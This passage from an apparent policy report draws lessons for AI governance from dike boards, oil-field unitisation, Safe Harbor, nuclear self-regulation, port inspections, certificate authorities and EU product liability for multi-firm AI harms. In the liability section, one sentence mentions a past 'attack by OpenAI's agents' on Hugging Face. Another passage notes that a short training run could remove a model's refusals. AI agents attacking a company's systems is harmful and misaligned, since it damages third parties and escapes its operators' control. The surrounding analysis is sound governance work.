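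Smallholders had spare labour but little cash, so a money levy was hard on them. In one Flemish district, the Oude Yevene, water management cost landowners the value of more than 200 litres of wheat per hectare in about a third of the years between 1383 and 1410. The number of landowners per 100 hectares fell from 41 in 1388 to 14 in 1550, by which time 28 people owned 45% of the land. The levy was one of several pressures on smallholders, who had also lost income from digging peat.

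The large owners then used their influence to hold spending down. After a storm in January 1565, the board of the Gaternisse district quickly repaired its dikes and raised some of them. The largest landowners thought this extravagant and forbade the board from making even emergency repairs without their approval. In a quieter district near Bruges, spending on water management never exceeded 10% of what landowners earned in rent.

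Soens argues that this reluctance to invest helped cause the floods of the period, which included at least sixteen severe storm surges between 1280 and 1570. This is plausible, but peat digging had also lowered the land, so some districts would have been hard to defend under any management. Large owners can't be the whole explanation either, because farms grew even larger in the seventeenth century, when historians count only one catastrophic surge. By then the boards in part of the area were more independent of the largest landowners, so control over the budget may have mattered more than the size of the holdings. Common maintenance removed the risk of one badly kept stretch, but it also allowed a few people to leave the whole dike too weak.

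A higher authority could help when owners disagreed. Van Tielhof finds that officials of the Burgundian and Habsburg rulers were better at brokering lasting settlements than the decentralised Dutch Republic that followed. Under the Republic, disputes dragged on for generations, and in 1751 a night-time fight between four villages over a small dike left one person dead. According to *Solidarity in water management* (2016), Dutch water boards traditionally relied on compulsory contributions to a common interest, and the state has been involved since the period of French rule around 1800. A national government can also do too little. De Botselier, Groen and colleagues (2025) judge in *Explaining the adaptation gap in Dutch coastal risk management through lock-in mechanisms* that the present Dutch flood programme doesn't offer enough protection beyond 2050.

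### Oil fields with many owners

Oil moves underground, so a well on one person's land can drain oil from under a neighbour's. American law traditionally gave the oil to whoever brought it to the surface. *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation* (Libecap and Wiggins, 1985) explains why this rule is wasteful. Each company drills many wells and pumps fast, before its neighbours can take the oil. The pressure in the rock falls, and dissolved gas escapes from the oil. The remaining oil thickens, and much of it stays trapped for good. On the Kelly-Snyder field in Texas, pressure fell by 46% between 1947 and 1952. A one-acre plot in Kilgore, Texas, had 27 wells.

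Under unitisation, the companies hand their production rights to a single operator and divide the net revenue by a formula. The operator can close unnecessary wells and pump gas or water back in to maintain pressure. A trade journal estimated in the 1940s that doing this early could raise production two to five times in fields with dissolved gas. Cooperation over part of a field is less efficient. The owners of the Slaughter field in Texas formed 28 units and had to drill 427 wells along the boundaries, at a cost of about $156 million, to stop oil from crossing between units.

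Despite these gains, negotiations often stall over the shares. The companies have to fix them permanently at the start, because once the operator has changed how the oil flows, nobody can tell whose land it came from. Each company also knows its own part of the field best. At the Prentice field in Texas, the owners' estimates of the rock's porosity differed by 60 to 100%, which helped delay agreement for nine years.

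Suppose the companies on a field would earn $60 million in total from separate wells, but $100 million under a single operator. One company expects $12 million from its own wells, but the formula gives it 10% of the unit, or $10 million. It refuses to join, even though there is an extra $40 million to share. The others could offer it 13%, but then every company would have a reason to claim that its land was unusually rich, and nobody could easily check. A small company with one good lease has more to gain by holding out than a large company with many leases on the field, which may lose on one and gain on another.

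Libecap and Wiggins compared three states with different rules. Most land in Wyoming was federal, while most oil land in Oklahoma and Texas was private.

| | Wyoming | Oklahoma | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| When companies can form a unit | Before anyone has found oil | After developing the field | After developing the field |
| Consent needed | A majority | 63%, weighted by acreage (85% until 1951) | Everyone |
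| Share of oil from fieldwide units, 1948 | 58% | 9% | 0% |
| Share of oil from fieldwide units, 1975 | 82% | 38% | 20% |

On federal land, companies usually form a unit before they know who has the best lease, so they can agree to divide the revenue by acreage. The government encourages companies to join by extending their leases and exempting them from a limit on how much land they may hold. Once drilling shows where the oil is, only leases in the proven area receive a share. A company that thinks the operator has neglected its lease can drill there itself. If it finds enough oil, the lease joins the proven area and the company recovers several times its drilling costs.

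After adjusting for the average size and depletion of each state's fields, Libecap and Wiggins estimated that in 1975 Wyoming's rules put 59 percentage points more of its oil under fieldwide units than Texas's rules would have, and Oklahoma's put 14 points more. At the average conditions of 1948 to 1975, the differences were 58 and 37 points. Three states are too few to separate the effect of these rules from everything else that differed, such as the larger leases on federal land. But in older federal fields, where drilling had come before negotiation, companies had the same incentives to join, yet their talks dragged on or collapsed as they did in Texas. Early agreement therefore probably explains much of Wyoming's success.

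Oklahoma's rule lets the state bind a minority of owners when agreement comes late. In a random sample of 261 units there, 134 lacked full approval, so the state had to make some owners join. Texas instead let willing companies form units around unwilling ones, which is why fields such as Slaughter ended up divided.

The small producers who held out in negotiations also lobbied legislatures against compulsory rules, and in Texas they defeated every such bill for 26 years. The Interstate Oil and Gas Compact Commission's *IOGCC Model Statute and Fieldwide Unitization References* describes Texas as the only major producing state still without a compulsory rule. Regulators therefore have a better chance of binding hold-outs if they act before the hold-outs have something valuable to defend.

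Mohan and Goorha (2011), in *Competition and Unitization in Oil Extraction*, argue that competition may sometimes work better than putting one operator in charge, because unit contracts leave some matters unsettled and can give too many parties a veto. Smith and Libecap (2001), in *Regulatory Remedies to the Common Pool*, examine why voluntary agreements may fail in fields that hold both oil and gas. An owner with mostly gas may want to sell the gas that oil producers need underground to maintain pressure. AI supply chains have a similar difficulty. A compute operator sells chip hours while a developer wants to protect a secret, and no single measure of output covers both.

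### A promise to woodpecker landlords

Landowners can also have a reason to destroy what the public wants them to protect. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pine trees in the south-eastern United States, and federal law restricts how people may use land where it lives. In the early 1990s, some owners in the Sandhills region of North Carolina cut down suitable pines before the birds could arrive.

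In 1995 the federal government offered landowners an agreement called Safe Harbor. Owners promise to do certain work for the protected birds already on their land, and the government promises not to add restrictions if more birds come. An owner who starts with two family groups and attracts three more must look after the original two, but may later use the land in ways that drive the other three away.

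*How effective is the Safe Harbor program* (Smith, Brust and colleagues, 2018) compared 30 woodpecker territories on enrolled land with 25 on other private land nearby, from before the programme until 2014. Outside the programme, the estimated chance that a territory was abandoned rose from 6% to 20% over 19 years. On enrolled land it stayed close to zero, probably because more of those territories received artificial nest holes (87% compared with 68%). But the birds on enrolled land did not lay more eggs or raise more young.

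The programme may not fully explain why birds were less likely to leave enrolled land, since owners had volunteered and the difference existed before they joined. For about a decade, a non-governmental organisation paid for most of the nest holes. Smith and colleagues think the programme failed to improve breeding partly because owners could choose among different kinds of work, and partly because its habitat standards did not predict breeding success. They still credit it with ending the widespread cutting of trees.

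The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2015), which runs the programme, reported that the number of family groups had risen by 25% since 1995 and attributed this to Safe Harbor "and related efforts". That figure has no comparison group, so it is weaker evidence than the Sandhills study. Existing agreements stayed in force when the government changed the bird's status from endangered to threatened, according to Tall Timbers' *Downlisting the Red-cockaded Woodpecker*.

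### Which of these rules would work for chips and weights?

The dike systems attached duties to each landholding, fixed each owner's share of the cost by rule, let a group of owners bind the rest, and had the backing of a public authority. Federal oil units worked similarly. Safe Harbor differs because joining is voluntary and no rule divides the cost, but it also attaches duties to particular land and relies on a public authority's promise. All these arrangements depended on knowing where the land was and who owned it. Some parts of an AI system are much easier to locate and trace to an owner than others.

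| | Chips | Secret weights | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a regulator locate them? | Large clusters, mostly; smuggled chips, often not | Authorised copies, from the developer's records | Copies on public services only |
| Can it measure them? | Yes, by processing performance | It can count authorised copies and test the model | It can test the model but not count the copies |
| Can it recall them? | Yes, if they are within its territory | Authorised copies only | No |

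Chips are the AI asset most like land. A law could attach a security duty to ownership, so that a lender who took over a cluster after a default would have to find an operator able to protect it. Owners could share the cost of inspections through a levy based on processing performance. At $20 a year for each H100, the owner of 10,000 would pay $200,000 a year. But chip owners, unlike Flemish landowners, can move their property to another country, and a heavy levy would encourage them to do so.

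If compute owners adopted Oklahoma's 63% rule and weighted votes by computing power, the five companies with 71% of the world's AI compute could bind the other owners, who could pass nothing without them. The five might keep the levy low, as the large landowners did in Flanders. Also requiring a majority of owners by number would give the smaller ones some protection. Patients and other outsiders would have no vote, like the tenants behind the dikes, so a public body would still have to set a minimum.

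A developer with secret weights can refuse to put the file on a host's machines until the host accepts its security terms, a power that oil companies lacked. If every host must agree before it gets a copy, a power to bind the minority is less important. A trade journal estimated in 1957 that fully unitised oil fields would yield 44% of their oil and partly unitised ones 39%, so a few missing owners did limited damage. With weights, however, a single insecure host could expose the file. Texas's approach of leaving out the unwilling would therefore work only if the developer also kept its weights away from them.

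Sharing the cost is harder than with chips, because the size of the file is a poor guide to how dangerous the model is or how much a host should spend to guard it. A fixed rule could still avoid some arguments, such as making the developer pay half the cost of any security a host adds for its model. Developers could also agree on how to pay for shared testing before they train their next models, as companies on federal land do before they drill. Agreement might be harder for developers, because they would know more about their chances than companies that haven't yet looked for oil, but it would probably be harder still once one developer has the most capable model.

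If a developer went bankrupt, a public authority could take charge of the weights and have them guarded or deleted, much as the count found new owners for neglected land. But this public backstop would be more limited than the one for dikes, because the authority could not reverse a leak of weights the way new owners could repair a broken dike.

The property approach works worst for published model weights, because a regulator can't collect levies from holders it can't identify or bind them by majority vote. The best time to impose duties is before publication, while the developer still has the only copies. Afterwards, a regulator can still impose duties on the companies that offer the model as a service and the owners of large computing clusters that run it.

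Regulators could adapt Safe Harbor to reach some of the firms that modify open-weight models. Downstream modifier D may avoid testing its version for dangerous abilities because a bad result could bring new duties or lawsuits, much as landowners cut down trees to avoid having woodpeckers. A regulator could promise not to penalise D for what it finds if D tests the model and reports the results promptly. Landowners may undo their improvements later, but D should not be free to sell a version it knows to be dangerous, so the promise to D would have to be narrower. The regulator should also choose the tests, since the woodpeckers bred no better when owners could choose their own measures.

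## How have other industries held many firms to one safety standard?

A dike board looks after one stretch of land, but nuclear plants, merchant ships and the companies that vouch for websites are scattered, as the parts of an AI system are. Most firms in each of these industries still follow a common safety standard. Private bodies do much of the checking, and others can shut out a firm that fails.

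### Nuclear plants and their private inspectors

In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission urged utilities to go beyond the government's rules by setting and policing higher standards of their own. That year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every American utility that runs a nuclear plant has belonged to it since. The utilities feared that another accident anywhere would turn the public against all of them. Rees named *Hostages of Each Other* after this shared risk, and he regards the industry's self-regulation as a surprising success.

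INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes a visit to each plant about every two years by a team of 15 to 20 people, including some on loan from other utilities. The team watches the staff at work and in simulated emergencies. The plant receives a written report and a rating from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced margin of safety), and INPO gives the rating to the utility's chief executive in private. The board that directs INPO is made up of executives from the utilities it reviews.

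INPO also collects reports of problems from every plant and warns the others. In its part of NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, INPO says that utilities must act on its two most serious kinds of warning, and that the next review team checks whether they have.

This "must" rests on an agreement among the utilities. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, notes that INPO has no legal authority over the utilities. If a utility ignores a problem, INPO's chief executive can complain to the utility's chief executive and then to its board of directors. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the utility, which would make insurance harder to get. The utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, reads INPO's reports for anything that affects whether it should cover a plant.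 As of 2007, INPO had never needed to suspend a utility.

The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps the legal power to license plants, write binding rules, send its own inspectors, fine utilities and close plants. Without the NRC, INPO's private pressure might be too weak. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, to little effect, before the NRC closed it in 1987 because operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then told the utility's directors that its management was unlikely to improve, and the top executives soon left.

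American plants have improved a great deal since then. In the early 1980s, a typical plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have made by running at full power all year, and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, the median plant produced over 91%, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns. Workers' accident rates and radiation doses had both fallen by a factor of 7.

These are INPO's own figures, and they have no comparison group. The NRC tightened its rules in the same period, and utilities earn more when their plants keep running, so INPO can't be responsible for all of the improvement. A 1998 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to model INPO's effect and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output (cited in Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*).

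The arrangement nearly failed at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. In 2002, workers found that acid had eaten a hole in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. Neither INPO, the private reviewer, nor the NRC, the regulator, had caught the problem in time. A few months earlier, the NRC had considered ordering the plant to shut down for an inspection but let it keep running. INPO blamed the plant's weak safety culture.

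### Does secrecy hide failures?

INPO keeps its reports confidential. The argument for this is that engineers will admit weaknesses to colleagues who promise not to publish them. NRC inspectors can read the reports at the plant but can't take copies away. INPO has also given the NRC some safety reports on condition that they stay secret, and in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992) a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold them from the public.

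Critics worry that the regulator will come to rely on work that nobody outside can check. GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's reviews in place of its own inspections. But the NRC had cut back one type of inspection in 1982 because INPO was doing something similar. The NRC had also decided about twelve times in two years not to issue a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry. The plants knew about these problems, but the public might not have. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices even in these cases.

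The campaign group Public Citizen later compared 56 INPO reports and evaluations with the NRC's assessments of the same plants, according to *Energy Daily*'s *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*. The Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants* says the group found that the NRC had noted fewer than half of the shortcomings INPO identified. The newspaper couldn't confirm that the leaked documents were genuine, and the NRC replied that INPO's inspections go beyond its own. INPO holds plants to a higher standard than the law, so the difference doesn't prove that the NRC overlooked violations, but people living near a plant had no way to find out whether it had.

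They still see only the NRC's grades, which barely distinguish between plants. For 2025, the NRC put 90 of 95 reactors in its top category, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. A regulator could publish more and still keep staff candid, for example by releasing each plant's overall rating but not what its staff said.

Camacho reports that the NRC plans fewer inspections, and that its chair justifies many of its planned changes by citing the industry's strong safety culture. He calls INPO's reviews "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". But of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors, only one has joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Some of the others say it is too early to commit, or that INPO's methods may not suit small reactors. The government may therefore rely more on a voluntary body while newcomers stay out of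 it.

Insurance may bring some firms into the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), since insurers refer to its practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price. Devanney argues in a critical blog post, *Why is INPO far more effective than*, that this is dangerous because the big utilities control INPO and have little reason to welcome competitors, and because INPO, as a monopoly, has no reason to keep its costs down.

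### Ships, flags and ports

Governments agree on international safety rules for ships through the International Maritime Organization, a United Nations agency. A shipowner can register a ship in almost any country, and that country, called the flag state, must enforce the rules on board. Some flag states have few inspectors and attract owners by requiring little of them.

Many flag states leave ship inspections to classification societies, private organisations that set standards for hulls and machinery and certify the ships that meet them. The shipowner chooses and pays the society, as polluting factories in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors. Shipowners also insure one another against claims for pollution and injury through mutual associations called clubs. Members share the cost of each other's accidents, so they have a reason to keep out badly maintained ships. Clubs normally require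 a ship to hold a valid certificate from a classification society.

All these checks failed with the *Erika*, a 24-year-old tanker registered in Malta. In December 1999, it broke in two off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. A French court found in 2008 that the Italian classification society RINA had rushed to renew the ship's certificate for commercial reasons. It convicted RINA of causing pollution, along with the ship's owner and manager and the oil company Total, which had vetted the ship carelessly before hiring it. France's highest court upheld the convictions in 2012. Port inspectors had also examined the *Erika* in the years before it sank and let it sail. Their visits last only hours, and they can't easily inspect the steel inside a full tank.

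Port inspections are still the main defence against a lax flag state. Under the 1982 Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), 27 maritime authorities in Europe and Canada inspect foreign ships that call at their ports. (Russia has been suspended since 2022.) If an inspector finds a serious fault, the port can detain the ship until the owner fixes it, and a detained ship earns nothing. The port doesn't need the flag state's cooperation to do this.

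Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026) reports 16,474 inspections in 2025. Inspectors found faults in 9,879 of these and detained the ship in 688, or 4.18% of all inspections. They also banned 19 ships from the region's ports, the most since before the pandemic. Most bans in the last three years followed repeated detentions.

The Paris MoU also places each flag on a white, grey or black list. It first asks how many detentions a flag would have if 7% of its inspections ended in one, and then allows for chance. A flag with N inspections over three years goes on the black list if its detentions exceed:

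0.07N + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93)

Ports detained ships under Cameroon's flag 44 times in 138 inspections between 2023 and 2025. The limit for that many inspections is 15 detentions, so Cameroon is on the black list, along with nine other flags. A flag reaches the white list if its ships are detained in clearly less than 7% of inspections. This is fairly lenient, since Panama is on the white list with a detention rate of 5.9%, well above the average. The lists also affect each ship's risk profile, so ships under a flag with a poor record are likely to get closer attention.

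The inspectors also rate the classification societies. They record whether the society should have caught a fault that led to a detention. In the last three years, they found such faults in 26 of 18,350 inspections for the Norwegian society DNV and in 11 of 273 for the Bulgarian Register of Shipping. RINA now has the highest rating. Shipowners still pay the societies, but the public can see which societies approve bad ships.

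It is harder to say whether port inspections have made ships safer. The detention rate rose from 2.99% in 2019 to 4.18% in 2025, which could mean that ships are in worse condition or that inspectors are better at finding the bad ones. The Paris MoU considers the rise a possible sign of falling standards but found no one kind of fault behind it. *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025* claims success for a similar agreement in Asia and the Pacific because casualty rates have fallen and correlate strongly with detention rates. But newer ships and better navigation equipment could also explain this.

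Port inspectors also can't check ships that don't enter their ports. The Paris MoU warns of substandard ships that only pass along its members' coasts, and of ships that sail under false flags with forged certificates.

### Web certificates and the browser makers

When someone visits their bank's website, the browser needs proof that the site belongs to the bank. A certificate authority, usually a private company, checks who controls the site and issues a digital certificate. Each browser comes with a list of authorities that its maker trusts. Any authority on the list can normally issue a certificate for any site, so web users' security depends on the least careful authority.

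In 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that had passed its audits, and created more than 500 false certificates. Somebody used one of them to impersonate Google and spy on about 300,000 users, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July but didn't tell the public. The break-in became public in late August because Chrome had extra protection for Google's own sites and warned a user in Iran. The browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities, and it was bankrupt within a month.

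Engineers at Google developed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of website certificates. A certificate authority sends each certificate to a log and gets back a signed timestamp, and since 2018 Chrome has rejected new certificates that lack one. The log combines the digital fingerprints of all its entries into a single fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters an old entry, so outsiders can catch tampering by comparing fingerprints. A log doesn't prevent an authority from issuing a false certificate, but a bank can search it for certificates for the bank's website that it never ordered.

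In 2015, Google found in the logs that Symantec, which had issued about 30% of the certificates in use, had created test certificates for Google's sites without permission. Two years later, an outside researcher found more unauthorised certificates in the logs. Google concluded that Symantec had failed to supervise partners who had issued at least 30,000 certificates, though Symantec said only 127 were faulty. Removing Symantec overnight would have broken a large part of the web, so Chrome stopped trusting Symantec's older certificates in two stages during 2018, which gave websites time to replace them. Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert.

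Google refined this approach with Entrust, one of the oldest certificate authorities. *Entrust in Trouble* (Ristić, 2024) reports persistent technical problems with Entrust's certificates going back to 2020. On 21 June 2024, Entrust admitted in a letter that it had not kept all the promises it made in 2020 (quoted in The Stack, *Google to block sites using Entrust certificates in bombshell move*). Six days later, Google announced in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates from November, citing six years of compliance failures and unmet commitments.

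Chrome uses the timestamps from the logs to tell old certificates from new ones, so websites could keep their existing certificates until they expired. Companies could also keep trusting Entrust on their own networks. Wilkinson (2024) replied for Entrust in *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* that the company was disappointed but understood what had led to the decision.

Certificate authorities and browser makers write their common rules in an industry group, the CA/Browser Forum. DigiCert, which competes with Entrust, explains that the browser makers, not the Forum, decide which certificate authorities to trust. Apple and Mozilla also dropped Entrust, each with its own cut-off date a little after Google's.

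A few companies therefore hold a power that in other industries belongs to a public regulator. Google has the most, because Chrome is by far the most widely used browser. Google also runs its own certificate authority, so it judges its competitors. It published its reasons for excluding Entrust, and much of the argument took place on open forums, but Entrust had no independent body to appeal to. In 2024, the EU passed a law that requires browsers to recognise certain certificates from authorities approved by member governments. Many security researchers objected that this would make it harder to exclude a careless authority.

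Nobody has a good count of how many false certificates went unnoticed before the logs existed, so it is hard to measure how much safer the web has become. The logs have at least changed how people discover false certificates. The DigiNotar break-in became public because one browser had special protection for one company's sites, while anyone could have found Symantec's certificates in the logs.

### The three systems compared

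| | US nuclear plants | Ships | Web certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard? | The NRC sets the legal minimum, INPO a higher standard | Governments by treaty; classification societies for hulls and machinery | Certificate authorities and browser makers together; each browser maker adds terms |
| Who inspects? | INPO's teams and NRC inspectors | Classification societies and port inspectors | Auditors whom the authorities hire; browser makers; anyone who searches the logs |
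| Who punishes? | INPO through executives, boards and insurance; the NRC by law | Ports, flag states and insurers | Browser makers |
| What does the public authority keep? | Licences, binding rules, fines and closure | Treaties, registration, detention and bans | Very little |
| What results did anyone measure? | Automatic shutdowns fell from six a year to none at most plants | Ports detained ships in 4.18% of inspections in 2025, up from 2.99% in 2019 | No reliable count of false certificates before the logs |
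| How did it fail? | Davis-Besse | The *Erika*; ships that avoid ports | DigiNotar |

### Who could play these parts in AI?

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members already warn one another about threats, is the closest match for INPO. It could send teams of engineers from several developers to review each member's security and testing, then give that member a private rating. But most utilities had local monopolies when they founded INPO, while AI developers would be showing their methods to direct competitors. AI developers also have less reason to help each other, because a developer may gain customers when a rival's model fails, whereas Three Mile Island hurt every utility. The accidents of 2026 brought political pressure on the whole industry, so developers' shared interest may grow if more accidents happen.

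INPO could also count events, such as automatic shutdowns, that nearly everyone in its industry accepted as signs of trouble. A well-run plant is usually both safer and more profitable, whereas an AI service can run for years without interruption and still help criminals plan attacks. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) calls nuclear power the closest parallel to frontier AI among the four industries it examines, although it recognises that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem less clear. It puts less weight on counting accidents than on records of how a developer makes its safety decisions. It also warns against formal compliance that hides problems, which research on Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster described as the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

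Insurers could require AI developers to share their audit reports, as the nuclear insurer requires plant operators to share INPO's. Kierans and colleagues cite research finding that insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly judge nuclear operators on how well they govern themselves, beyond what the law requires. However, insurers don't have a long record of AI losses from which to set premiums. A company as rich as Google may also decide to carry the risk itself.

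AI auditors resemble classification societies, and both are paid by the firms they inspect. A government testing institute could act as the port inspectors do, repeating some of the auditors' tests and publishing how often each auditor had approved something it shouldn't have. This would require many audits, since the Paris MoU rates a classification society only after 60 inspections in three years. If six frontier developers each had one audit a year, a single auditor who did them all would reach only 18 in that time. The method would work much better for the many firms that modify and deploy AI, if governments can agree on what to check. A port inspector can test whether a fire door closes, and treaties specify the correct result, but AI has few tests of this kind.

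Compute operators and app stores could act like browser makers. An operator such as C, in the hospital example, could refuse to host a model without a valid audit, and an app store could refuse applications built on such a model. They could apply these rules in many countries without waiting for a law. Deciding separately, as the browser makers did with Entrust, would also be less likely to break competition law than agreeing on a joint boycott.

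But a browser maker loses very little by excluding a certificate authority, while a cloud operator that turns away a developer may lose one of its biggest customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also own stakes in developers that use their clouds. Three companies take 61% of cloud revenue, so a developer that all three rejected would have few places to go and would need a right of appeal to an outside body.

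The gradual exclusion of Entrust would be only partly useful as a precedent. Operators could refuse a developer's new models but keep the existing ones running, so that hospitals didn't suddenly lose a system they relied on. The gradual approach worked with Entrust because its old certificates expired within about a year and websites could easily buy new ones elsewhere. A model has no expiry date, and the existing version may be the dangerous one. Operators would need to set a date for withdrawing it, and a hospital might need many months to test a replacement.

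Large buyers, such as governments and hospital groups, could also refuse to buy AI systems that had not passed an independent test, much as oil companies vet tankers before hiring them. However, Total's vetting of the *Erika* shows that a buyer's checks can be superficial. A single hospital also has little bargaining power and few experts, so buyers would do better to share one set of tests.

Developers could copy the public logs too. If A recorded a fingerprint of each model version with its test results, hospital group E could confirm that its supplier had started from the version the auditors tested. The log would be less informative than it is for websites, because a bank can recognise a certificate it didn't order, but nobody can tell from a model's fingerprint whether the model is dangerous. Logging would also be harder to enforce. Chrome can reject an unlogged certificate on every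 computer that runs it. A cloud company could refuse to run an unlogged model, but someone with the weights and their own chips could run it anyway.

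## Who pays when harm passes through several hands?

Inspections and audits will not prevent every accident. Suppose hospital group E's treatment system recommends a wrong dose, and a patient needs lifelong care as a result. The loss is €10 million, and a court finds that developer A's model, downstream modifier D's changes and E's staff all contributed.

Under fault liability, the patient has to show that a firm was careless, for example that D skipped a test that a competent firm would have run. Under strict liability, the patient only needs to show that D's product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, no matter how careful D was.

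Fault is hard to establish with AI, partly because lawyers disagree about what a firm should foresee. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst's argument that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless people can explain how the system works. Blycha and colleagues answer that a firm only has to foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it happens, and that the kind of harm AI agents do is now well known from published accidents. Their view seems stronger in E's case, since any hospital knows that a treatment system might recommend a wrong dose. But the patient would still have to show what E should have done about that risk.

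When several firms are liable, the law must also decide how much the patient can claim from each. Under several liability, each firm pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the patient can claim the whole loss from any one of them, and that firm can then try to recover the others' shares. Suppose the court assigns 50% of the responsibility to A, 30% to D and 20% to E, and D is insolvent and uninsured.

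| | Several liability | Joint and several: A absorbs D's share | Joint and several: A and E divide D's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient recovers | €7 million | €10 million | €10 million |
| A bears | €5 million | €8 million | €7.14 million |
| E bears | €2 million | €2 million | €2.86 million |
| Patient bears | €3 million | Nothing | Nothing |

In the last column, A and E divide D's €3 million in proportion to their own shares, as German and French law generally require.

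Joint and several liability makes A pay more than its share. But A chose to do business with D and could have insisted that D buy insurance, while the patient may never have heard of D. The rule is harder to defend when the solvent firm is only 5% responsible, and it could discourage large developers from supplying small modifiers.

### Which firms the EU's new rules reach

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the EU's 1985 rules on defective products. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Manufacturers are strictly liable for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property not used solely for work, and for damage to data not used for work at all. Only natural persons can be the injured party, so Hugging Face could not use the Directive to recover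 its own losses from the attack by OpenAI's agents.

The introductory recitals of the *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treat software as a product even if customers only reach it through the cloud. They also treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer, which covers D. They don't mention general-purpose models, but a component can be any intangible item built into a product, so A is probably the manufacturer of a component. In that case, A is liable if its model was defective and made D's system defective, unless A proves that the fault lay in D's design or in instructions D gave it.

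The Directive doesn't cover E if E only uses D's system. E would become a manufacturer if it developed a system for its own use, put its name on someone else's, or substantially modified one and put it into service. Otherwise the patient needs a claim against E under French law. In 2011, the EU's Court of Justice considered a similar case, in which a faulty heated mattress had burned a 13-year-old boy during surgery in Besançon. The court held that the old directive did not govern the hospital's liability, because the hospital had not made the mattress, but that French law could still make the hospital pay without proof of fault. The new Directive doesn't affect such national claims either. The European Commission proposed a separate law in 2022 to help people bring other claims over AI, but withdrew it in 2025, according to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026).

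Under the Directive, the patient can claim the full €10 million from A. A and D are jointly and severally liable, and A can't reduce the claim by pointing to mistakes by E's staff. The court's percentages matter only when A tries to recover money from the others, and the Directive leaves that recovery to national law. If national law gave A no claim against E, A would bear the whole €10 million.

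Compute operator C might be liable in rare cases. A digital service counts as a component if a product can't function without it and the manufacturer has integrated it. The recitals exclude internet access but don't mention cloud hosting, so a patient could argue that C is liable for an outage that caused an injury. Compute owner B provides no such service and probably can't be held liable.

### Modified models, free models and contracts

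A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes the manufacturer of the modified product. Where product-safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a hazard, changes the nature of an existing one or increases the risk. A short training run that removed a model's refusals could therefore count as substantial, even though it would fall far below the threshold in the European Commission's one-third test.

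D could avoid liability as a modifier by proving that the defect was in a part it had not changed. This defence is much harder to apply to a neural network than to a refurbished washing machine, because further training can alter weights throughout the model.

A remains responsible for modifications it authorises, and for defects in software updates under its control. If D orders extra training through A's interface, A has probably authorised the resulting modification. Publishing the weights is less likely to count as authorisation, because under the recitals, merely making integration technically possible is not consent to it.

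Critics of AI liability often point to open-weight models, and the Directive does leave a gap there. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If A's model qualified, D, not A, would be liable for its defects. With D insolvent, the patient could claim only from E, and would recover just €2 million if French law limited E's liability to its own share.

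But the exemption may be narrower than it looks. A free product can still be commercial, and a company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid services may be acting commercially. Many open-weight licences also restrict use too much to count as open source. Courts have not yet decided how these rules apply to models.

Contracts can also shift the cost onto smaller firms. A's standard terms might require D to reimburse A for every claim. The Directive stops A from using those terms against the patient, but not from collecting from D. Its one special protection for small software firms lets a manufacturer agree not to seek reimbursement from a small supplier, which doesn't help D because D is the customer. A legislature could protect firms like D by barring large developers from passing on the cost of defects in their own models. A would collect nothing if D were insolvent,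 so A has some reason not to shift too much risk onto customers who can't afford it.

### Can the patient prove the cause?

An AI system's errors can be so hard to trace that the right to compensation may be worth little. The Directive tries to deal with this through disclosure and presumptions. Once the patient has shown that a claim is plausible, the court can order A and D to hand over relevant evidence, and if either refuses, the court presumes that its product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, for instance by lacking the logs that the law requires. (The AI Act's own logging duty for medical devices starts only in August 2028.)

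If the case is still excessively difficult for technical reasons, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The patient doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. A and D can rebut all of these presumptions.

This should help patients who know which system treated them. It does much less for cyberattack victims who can't tell which model the attacker used, because they have no defendant to demand evidence from.

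A also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific knowledge while the model was under its control. Developers will probably rely on this when a model behaves in a way that did not appear in testing. But the recitals state that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm the product causes, so courts will have to reconcile this with the defence.

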